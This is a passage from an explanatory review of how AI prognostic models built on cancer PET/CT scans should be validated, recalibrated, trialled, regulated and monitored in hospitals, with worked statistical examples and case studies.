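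With 60 relapses, the multiplier has a 95% interval of about 0.42 to 0.75. The middle group's risk is therefore between 15% and 24%, and that whole range is below the threshold. A centre with 60 patients and 12 relapses would get an interval of 11% to 32% for the same group, which is too wide to tell whether its patients need chemotherapy.

### When the baseline is not enough

If the slope is clearly different from 1, the team can recalculate each prediction from the fitted regression, using both a and b. This pulls extreme risks towards the average or spreads similar ones apart, but it can't improve the ranking.

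Refitting the model itself makes sense when it ranks patients worse than their case mix would explain, or when its errors are concentrated in one kind of patient. Van Calster and colleagues describe a coronary artery disease model that had an AUC of 0.69, a calibration intercept of −1.04 and a calibration slope of 0.63 among 4,888 Austrian patients. Researchers with data on more than 2,000 patients with the disease re-estimated the effect of every predictor, and calibration improved. A cancer centre with 60 relapses could perhaps refit a survival model with a few inputs, but not a deep network.

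An updated model needs to be tested on patients who were not used to update it, such as later patients from the same centre. In the example above, the updated risks add up to exactly 60 relapses because the team chose the multiplier to produce that total. They would match even if 60 was unusually low for that centre. If every hospital is supposed to update the baseline before using the model, the validation should test that procedure too, by setting the baseline on each hospital's earlier patients and checking it on later ones.

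### Net benefit and added value

Net benefit measures whether a model's errors matter for a decision. It counts the patients whom doctors would rightly treat and subtracts a penalty for those they would treat unnecessarily:

net benefit = true positives ÷ n − (false positives ÷ n) × t ÷ (1 − t)

Here n is the number of patients and t is the risk at which doctors would treat. A threshold of 25% gives a weight of 0.25 ÷ 0.75, or one third, which implies that doctors would accept treating up to three patients who wouldn't relapse in order to treat one who otherwise would. The table applies this calculation to the same 300 patients and adds an invented rule based on cancer stage.

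| Who gets chemotherapy | Would relapse | Would not relapse | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Everyone | 60 | 240 | −0.067 |
| Patients with advanced stage | 33 | 87 | 0.013 |
| Risk of 25% or more, original model | 51 | 149 | 0.004 |
| Risk of 25% or more, updated model | 32 | 68 | 0.031 |

The original model ranks patients better than stage does (an AUC of 0.66 against 0.59) but leads to worse decisions. After updating, it leads to better decisions than stage does. Its net benefit is 0.018 higher, equivalent to correctly treating 1.8 more patients per 100 without treating any more patients unnecessarily.

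Poor calibration can make a model harmful. At a treatment threshold of 35%, the original model would select the 100 patients in the top group, whose actual risk is 32%. Its net benefit would be −0.015, which is worse than the net benefit of 0 from treating nobody.

*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) advises choosing the threshold on medical grounds, based on the consequences of each kind of error. Because doctors and patients weigh these consequences differently, researchers usually plot net benefit across a range of reasonable thresholds, which gives a decision curve. The range matters because a model may not help at every threshold. For example, at thresholds below 38%, using the breast cancer model that Riley and colleagues tested was no better than treating everyone.

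Van Calster and colleagues warn against using accuracy, the share of patients classified correctly. In the example, the updated model has a higher net benefit than treating nobody, even though its accuracy is lower (68% versus 80%).

A decision curve doesn't compensate for a weak test of the model. *A deep learning-based prognostic model for diffuse large B-cell lymphoma* reports a decision curve for a PET/CT model with an AUC of about 0.95. The test set was 63 patients drawn at random from a group of 209, so the curve provides little evidence about decisions at another hospital.

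The added value of a scan model also depends on what it is compared with. The projection network for lymphoma had an AUC 0.06 higher than the International Prognostic Index but 0.05 lower than three simple PET measurements. A useful comparison starts with a model containing everything doctors already have, such as stage, age and HPV status, plus tumour volume, since some radiomics signatures measure little else. The team then fits a second model to the same development data with the network's score added, freezes both models, and applies them to the same external patients. It should report the differences in C-index and net benefit, each with a confidence interval. The oral cancer review found few comparisons with stage or other standard systems, and machine learning generally performed about as well as those systems.

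### Variation between centres

Suppose five centres test a model and obtain C-indices of 0.72, 0.69, 0.66, 0.61 and 0.57, each with a standard error of 0.03. A random-effects summary allows for real differences in the C-index between centres and separates them from chance variation.

1. The standard errors are equal, so the summary is the plain average, 0.65.
2. The variance of the five results is 0.00365. Chance alone would produce 0.03², or 0.0009. The remaining 0.00275 is the estimated variance of the true values, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.052.
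3. The standard error of the average is √(0.00365 ÷ 5), or 0.027. The 95% confidence interval is 0.65 ± 1.96 × 0.027, or about 0.60 to 0.70.
4. For a new centre, the team combines the variation between centres with the uncertainty in the average: √(0.00275 + 0.027²) = 0.059. It multiplies this by 3.18, the value from the t-distribution with 5 − 2 = 3 degrees of freedom. The 95% prediction interval is 0.65 ± 0.19, or about 0.46 to 0.84.

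The confidence interval describes the average C-index across centres like these. A hospital considering the model needs the prediction interval, which extends from worse than chance to very good. On the same assumptions, the true C-index at a new centre has roughly a one-in-four chance of being below 0.60.

The prediction interval is this wide partly because five centres give a poor estimate of how much centres differ. With ten centres and the same spread, it would be about 0.52 to 0.78. *Meta-analysis of prediction model performance across multiple studies* (Snell, Ensor and colleagues, 2017) recommends a more cautious confidence interval when there are few centres. Here, that interval would be 0.575 to 0.725. The paper's simulations showed that true C-indices are often skewed across studies, so it advises converting each C-index to log-odds before averaging. This changes the prediction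 interval to about 0.45 to 0.81.

Calibration can vary even more. Snell, Hua and colleagues (2016), in *Multivariate meta-analysis of individual participant data*, developed a breast cancer survival model with data on 7,435 patients from eight countries. They left out one country at a time for testing and compared three ways of setting the baseline.

| Baseline used in the new country | Average calibration slope | 95% prediction interval | Chance of good performance |
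|---|---|---|---|
| Taken from the geographically closest country | 0.96 | 0.15 to 1.77 | 15% |
| Average of the other countries | 0.99 | 0.41 to 1.58 | 22% |
| Estimated in the new country | 1.00 | 0.93 to 1.08 | 67% |

Good performance meant a C-index of at least 0.7 and a slope between 0.9 and 1.1. The slope in this study compares predicted and observed event rates over time, so a wrong baseline affects it. The average slopes are all close to 1, so they don't reveal the problem. The team estimated each local baseline from the same patients it then used for testing, so the 67% figure is probably somewhat too high.

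### Results by scanner and patient group

Opposite errors within one hospital can cancel out in an overall result. Suppose 200 patients are scanned on an older machine and 200 on a newer one, and 40 relapse in each group. The newer machine produces sharper images, and the model gives higher risks for them, as the lymphoma projection network did. The model predicts 32 relapses in the older machine's group and 48 in the newer machine's group. The overall O/E is a perfect 1.0, but it is 1.25 for the older machine and 0.83 for the newer one.

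A team should compare the two groups' values directly, because each group's 95% interval includes 1 and checking them separately might suggest that both are fine. The ratio of the two values is 1.5, with an interval of about 1.01 to 2.2, which is modest evidence of a real difference. The team would still need two reconstructions of the same scans to show that the images are responsible.

Riley and colleagues recommend the same checks for groups defined by sex or ethnicity, partly to see whether a model is less accurate for some people. In head and neck cancer, HPV status is an obvious addition, especially if the model doesn't use it as an input. A team should choose the groups in advance, because if it tests many small groups, the model will appear to perform poorly in a few by chance.

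### The Dutch retest in oesophageal cancer

In *External validation of 18F-FDG PET-based radiomic models*, Valkema, Beukinga and colleagues (2023) reported both ranking and calibration, then tried to repair what had failed. They tested regression models, not deep-learning models. Each combined tumour stage with one radiomic feature from a PET scan taken after chemotherapy and radiotherapy. The models were meant to detect cancer remaining in the oesophagus, because patients with none left might be able to avoid surgery.

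The developers had built their models on data from 73 patients at one hospital, and the best AUC was 0.81 after a correction for overfitting. Valkema and colleagues applied six of the models to 189 patients from four other Dutch institutes. All the scans followed the EARL1 standard.

The AUCs fell to between 0.57 and 0.64. The calibration slopes were between 0.14 and 0.16, and their confidence intervals all included 0. If two patients have predictions of 20% and 80%, their predicted odds differ by a factor of 16, but with a slope of 0.16 their actual odds would differ by a factor of about 1.6. The intercepts ranged from −2.08 to 0.97, so for the same patients, some models' predictions were far too high on average and others' were too low.

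The team also set a cut-off for each model that would detect 90% of the patients with remaining cancer. For the model whose average prediction was closest to the actual rate, 79% of the patients above the cut-off had remaining cancer, the same percentage as among all 189 patients, so being above the cut-off didn't indicate a higher risk. Recalibration couldn't have helped much, because it would have moved nearly everyone's prediction close to the average.

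Much of the failure seems to have come from tumour stage rather than the scans. In the development data, seven of the nine patients with early-stage tumours had no cancer left, so the models gave stage a very large weight. At the four institutes, only 12 of 41 patients with early-stage tumours had no cancer left. Valkema and colleagues think overfitting was probably the main cause, though scanners and outlining may have contributed. The AUC improved when they used scans from only one manufacturer and fell when they included only adenocarcinoma, the most common tumour type in the group.

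They then combined all 262 patients, standardised the radiomic features for each scanner model, and built new models.

| AUC for remaining cancer | On the patients used for fitting | Corrected for overfitting |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical variables only | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Clinical variables and radiomics | 0.75 | 0.65 |

Radiomics appeared to improve the model until the team corrected for overfitting. A different method of combining the features with clinical variables reached an average AUC of 0.73 in repeated random splits, but the team had used every available patient, leaving none for an independent test.

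## What must be shown before a model guides treatment?

A model helps patients only if its predictions change some treatment decisions and those patients do better as a result. External validation cannot show either. Hospitals should therefore run the model on new patients without showing clinicians its predictions, test it on images from their own scanners, and compare care with and without it in a trial. No PET or CT network that predicts relapse or survival appears to have completed such a trial or received authorisation from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), although the agency has authorised similar tools for other kinds of image.

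### Why an accurate prediction may not help

Net benefit assumes that treatment works. In the previous section's example, the updated model selected 100 of 300 patients for chemotherapy, and 32 of them would relapse without it. If chemotherapy prevents a quarter of those relapses, eight patients benefit. If it prevents none, all 100 have the side effects without any benefit. The model's AUC and calibration are the same in both cases.

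The rule based on stage selected 120 patients, 33 of whom would relapse, so it would also prevent about eight relapses. The model's advantage over stage is that 20 fewer patients would have chemotherapy, which a trial that counted only relapses would not detect.

The German PETAL trial, published in 2018, shows that acting on a correct prediction may not help patients. After two cycles of treatment for aggressive lymphoma, doctors used PET to identify 108 patients who were responding poorly. These patients had a worse outlook than the others. The researchers randomly assigned 52 of them to continue standard treatment and 56 to switch to a more intensive one. Two years later, 42% of those assigned to standard treatment and 32% of those assigned to intensive treatment were alive without progression or another event. That difference could be due to chance, but the intensive treatment clearly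 caused more side effects.

Routine records can't replace such a trial. ArteraAI Breast predicts the spread of breast cancer from pathology slides. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for it reports that, among high-risk patients, the cancer spread within five years in 8.8% of those who had chemotherapy and 7.3% of those who had only hormone-blocking drugs. Doctors probably gave chemotherapy to the patients they were most worried about, so the difference doesn't show that chemotherapy was useless.

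*AI as an intervention* recommends starting from the patient outcome and working backwards to the prediction task. Developers of a lymphoma model would first ask what doctors could offer a high-risk patient. If no better treatment exists, the prediction may still help doctors plan follow-up, but it cannot improve the choice of treatment.

### Running the model silently

In a silent run, the frozen model processes each new patient's scan in the hospital's normal workflow, but clinicians don't see the result. *STEP* (2026) cites a review that found 75 such evaluations of medical AI in 16 countries. According to *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, there is no formal guidance on how to do silent runs, and researchers call them by different names.

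A silent run can reveal that a model performs no better than chance. *The silent trial* describes a model that detects blocked kidneys in infants from images. Its AUC was 0.90 in development and 0.50 in the silent run. The team found that the patients' ages, the side of the blocked kidney and the image format all differed from the development data. After corrections, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two independent silent datasets.

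Most examples of silent runs in cancer imaging involve detection. In *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, a British hospital group hid the software's output from radiologists and used the results to choose the software's settings and prepare a safety case. Nobody appears to have published a silent run of a PET or CT network that predicts relapse or survival.

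Such a run should measure more than accuracy. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* lists missing data, delays, and how often the model is used on patients it was not designed for. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* adds tests with difficult inputs, such as images with severe metal artefacts. Those tests would suit head and neck cancer, where dental fillings often spoil the scan.

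A hospital with 50 eligible patients a year would collect about 12 in three months. If the software fails on 20% of scans, the chance of seeing at least one failure among those 12 patients is 93%. If it fails on 2%, the chance is only 22%.

Accuracy takes much longer to measure, because a two-year prediction can't be checked until two years have passed. *AI as an intervention* suggests measuring an earlier outcome linked to the important one. For lymphoma, this could be the response on the scan at the end of treatment, although a model could predict that response well and still miss later relapses. If the hospital can wait, a silent run provides an unusually clean test, because the predictions have not influenced anyone's treatment.

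### A local acceptance test

A local acceptance test checks whether the model behaves on a hospital's own scanners as it did in the multicentre validation. Staff confirm that the software reads the dose, weight and image units correctly. They then reconstruct some recent scans with both the hospital's settings and settings from the validation, and compare the risk scores. The test doesn't require patient outcomes, so staff can finish it in days.

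The hospital should decide in advance how much disagreement it will accept. Suppose it wants no more than 5% of patients to change risk group because of reconstruction. If it tests 30 patients and none changes group, the true share could still be almost 10%, at 95% confidence. To rule out a share above 5%, it would need about 60 patients with no changes.

The ArteraAI Breast summary reports a similar experiment with slide scanners. Staff at three US laboratories scanned slides from 50 patients on five days. On one of the two scanner models, 48 patients had the same risk category in all 15 scans. The other two had scores close to the cut-off of 30. One of them was classed as high-risk in one of five scans at the first laboratory, in all five at the second and in three at the third. The same slides went to every laboratory, so the experiment measured differences in scanning but not in how hospitals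 prepare tissue. Similarly, reconstructing a PET scan twice can't show the effect of a different dose or waiting time.

### Comparing care with and without the model

Before a full trial, *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* recommends a small study in which clinicians see the model's predictions. This study can show whether clinicians understand the output, when they overrule it, and whether they rely on it too much. A randomised trial then assigns some patients to care with the model and others to usual care, and compares survival, relapse, side effects and quality of life.

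Trials of model-guided treatment can be very large, because the model can help only the patients whose treatment it changes. Suppose it changes treatment for 20% of patients and lowers their relapse risk from 30% to 20%. If the other 80% have a 20% risk with or without the model, overall relapse falls only from 22% to 20%. A trial would need about 6,500 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

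A more efficient trial would run the model on every patient but randomise only those for whom the model and usual care would lead to different treatments. Under the same assumptions, it would need to screen around 2,900 patients and randomise about 580, or 290 per group. This design works only if doctors can state which treatment they would usually choose before they see the prediction.

Large trials of AI in cancer imaging are possible. In Sweden's MASAI trial, researchers assigned more than 105,000 women to breast screening with or without AI support. Screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI group. But screening finds a cancer within weeks, while researchers testing a prognostic model have to wait years for relapses.

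*The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an analysis of 8,532 registered trials, notes that researchers are often testing software that is still changing. A trial of a prognostic model should use one version throughout, or its result will apply to a mixture of versions.

### Tools the FDA has authorised

The FDA has authorised several tools that predict cancer risk or outcomes from images. The four in the table analyse mammograms, pathology slides or MRI scans.

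| Tool | Authorised | Input | Patients tested | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clairity Breast | May 2025 | 2D mammograms | 44,112 at five US sites | AUC of 0.70 for breast cancer within five years |
| ArteraAI Prostate | July 2025 | Biopsy slides | 886 at three US sites | Spread within ten years: 28.1% if high-risk, 3.3% if low-risk |
| ArteraAI Breast | May 2026 | Slides of removed tumours, age, tumour size, lymph node status | 1,271 at three US sites | Spread within five years: 8.7% if high-risk, 0.9% if low-risk |
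| TumorSight Risk | October 2026 | Breast MRI, pathology and clinical data | 2,138 at several centres | Recurrence-free at five years: 89.6% if high-risk, 95.5% if low-risk |

Clairity Breast, which the FDA's documents call Allix5, predicts a first cancer, not the outcome of an existing one. Innolitics' *Allix5*, a copy of the FDA's decision summary, reports that the five study sites had supplied no training data and that the AUC exceeded a preset goal of 0.64. The cancers it predicts include some already present at the time of the mammogram, so part of the task is detection. According to the label, scores above 10% may greatly overestimate risk. The first patient received a score in February 2026, according to Imaging Technology News (2026).

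A newer tool, Mammo Risk, makes similar predictions from 3D mammograms. *FDA Clears DeepHealth's AI that Can Predict Five-Year Breast Cancer Risk* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) reports that the tool works with machines from several manufacturers.

The two ArteraAI tools and TumorSight Risk are prognostic models. The FDA concluded in its summary for ArteraAI Prostate that the tool's "probable benefits outweigh the probable risks" and that it may reduce under- or overtreatment. None of the tests in the table compared treatment with and without the tool.

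A multicentre test can also depend mostly on one hospital. In the ArteraAI Breast study, 81% of the patients came from a single site. Another site supplied 54 patients. At the overall risk of 3.6%, only about two of them would be expected to have their cancer spread within five years, which is too few to judge the tool's accuracy at that site.

TumorSight Risk is the closest of the four to a PET or CT network because it predicts recurrence from a scan. OncLive's *FDA Clears TumorSight Risk, an MRI-Derived AI Recurrence Tool* (2026) reports that high-risk patients had 2.8 times the recurrence rate of low-risk patients, or 2.2 times after adjustment for clinical factors. But 1,815 of the 2,138 patients were in the low-risk group, and the published percentages imply roughly 82 recurrences in that group within five years, compared with 34 in the high-risk group. A low-risk result alone would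 therefore be a poor reason to omit treatment.

The FDA also clears CT software for other purposes. *FDA Clears Chest CT AI Software* (Hall, 2026) describes a chest CT product that measures lung nodules and calcium in the heart's arteries. Its clearance does not cover predicting survival.

### What US and European regulators require

Clairity Breast and ArteraAI Prostate were each the first of its kind, so the FDA wrote requirements for each new type of device. Later products can be cleared by showing that they are substantially equivalent to an authorised one, as ArteraAI Breast was.

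The FDA (2025) order for Clairity Breast sets out much of what a multicentre validation should contain. The manufacturer must write a protocol in advance, test the model on independent and representative patients, and report results for ranking and calibration by site, patient group and imaging system. It must also show that the output is reproducible across acquisition settings and have a plan for monitoring the model after launch.

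The FDA (2025) order for ArteraAI Prostate sets less detailed requirements for cancer prognosis software. They include independent clinical data, reproducibility and results by patient group, but they don't specifically mention calibration or a monitoring plan. Neither order requires a trial showing that patients have better outcomes.

A predetermined change control plan lets a manufacturer make specified changes without a new application each time. The plans for both ArteraAI tools cover new slide scanners. The manufacturer tests each scanner against agreed criteria and updates the label if it passes. The FDA authorised the plan for ArteraAI Breast, according to the agency's record. The manufacturer of a PET model could seek a similar plan for new scanners or reconstructions. A plan limited to scanners would not cover retraining the network, and a change outside the plan that could significantly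 affect safety or effectiveness would need a new submission.

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation has applied since 26 May 2021. It normally puts software that informs treatment decisions in class IIa or higher, so an independent organisation called a notified body has to assess the software. The manufacturer needs clinical evidence and a system for monitoring the product after launch. Hospitals that build software for their own patients can avoid some of these requirements under strict conditions, one of which is that no equivalent commercial product meets the need.

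The EU's AI Act adds requirements, including data quality, record-keeping and human oversight, for medical AI that must be assessed by a notified body. These requirements were originally due to apply from 2 August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to 2 August 2028.

### Monitoring after introduction

Detecting a failing prognostic model from patient outcomes can take years. Suppose an upgrade to a scanner's image reconstruction causes a model to predict an average two-year risk of 30% when the true risk is 20%. A hospital would need about 150 patients for an 80% chance of detecting the error. At 50 patients a year, recruitment would take three years and the last patients would need two more years of follow-up, so the hospital would learn of the problem five years after the upgrade.

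Monitoring the predictions gives an earlier warning. In the lymphoma projection network, newer reconstruction settings raised the median predicted risk by 0.09. Given how widely the network's predictions varied, a hospital that had already reliably established its average predicted risk could detect a shift of that size in about 28 patients, or seven months. A sicker group of patients could cause the same shift, so staff would also have to check whether the case mix had changed. Repeating the acceptance test on the day of the upgrade would reveal the shift even sooner.

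Hospitals can also check each scan before the model uses it. The methods that CURE-OOD tested for detecting unfamiliar scans performed poorly, so it is safer to use simple checks of the recorded settings, the time between injection and scan, the liver SUV and the image noise. If any of these is outside the range in which the model was tested, the model should not make a prediction.

A hospital could agree on triggers like these before it starts using the model.

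| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| New scanner, reconstruction or model version | Stop predictions until the acceptance test is repeated |
| More rejected scans than in the silent run | Look for a change in protocol or data transfer |
| Shift in the average predicted risk | Compare the case mix, then the images |
| Observed relapses clearly differ from predicted relapses | Recalibrate, then test on later patients |
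| Ranking no better than stage across pooled hospitals | Withdraw the model |

Recalibrating a model can be risky once doctors act on its predictions. If relapses are rarer than predicted because high-risk patients received stronger treatment, adjusting the model to the lower rate could lead doctors to withhold that treatment from similar patients. Hospitals therefore need to record each prediction and the treatment that followed.

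The manufacturer and the hospital have to share responsibility for monitoring a model. Under the FDA's order for Clairity Breast, the manufacturer must monitor performance, look for the causes of any change and tell users the current results. But the manufacturer may not know that a hospital has changed its reconstruction settings, so someone at the hospital must report such changes and have the authority to switch the model off. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found many calls for clear ownership and rules for retiring models, but little direct evidence of how hospitals do this.

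### Broad external validation or repeated local validation?

Researchers disagree about which kind of test a model must pass before it is used. *From bedside to bench* considers external validation essential for any tool used outside the place where it was developed. Testing in many places can show whether the link between the predictors and the outcome is stable, and protects hospitals that have too few patients to run their own test. The article also accepts that one model may not be accurate for every group of patients.

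Supporters of local validation reply that good results elsewhere don't guarantee accuracy at a particular hospital. *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models* describes growing calls to test a model at each site before use and again afterwards. Van Calster and his co-authors also favour local testing. The kidney model is evidence for their view, because no earlier external result could have revealed a later change in image format.

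*Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* argues that the test should match where the model will be used and how serious its consequences are. A hospital that builds a model for its own patients could start by testing it on later patients and running it silently, without its predictions affecting care, but a model meant for many hospitals needs testing at many.

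Validating a model at each hospital works best when outcomes are common and known quickly, as in detecting disease on X-rays. For a model that predicts relapse after cancer treatment, a full local test could take a single hospital more than a decade. Requiring one would in practice keep the model out of most hospitals or encourage tests too small to be informative. It is more realistic to require broad external validation of the model's accuracy, plus a local acceptance test for scanner problems, which can be found without waiting for relapses. A large cancer centre with hundreds of eligible patients a year could reasonably require local outcome data as well.
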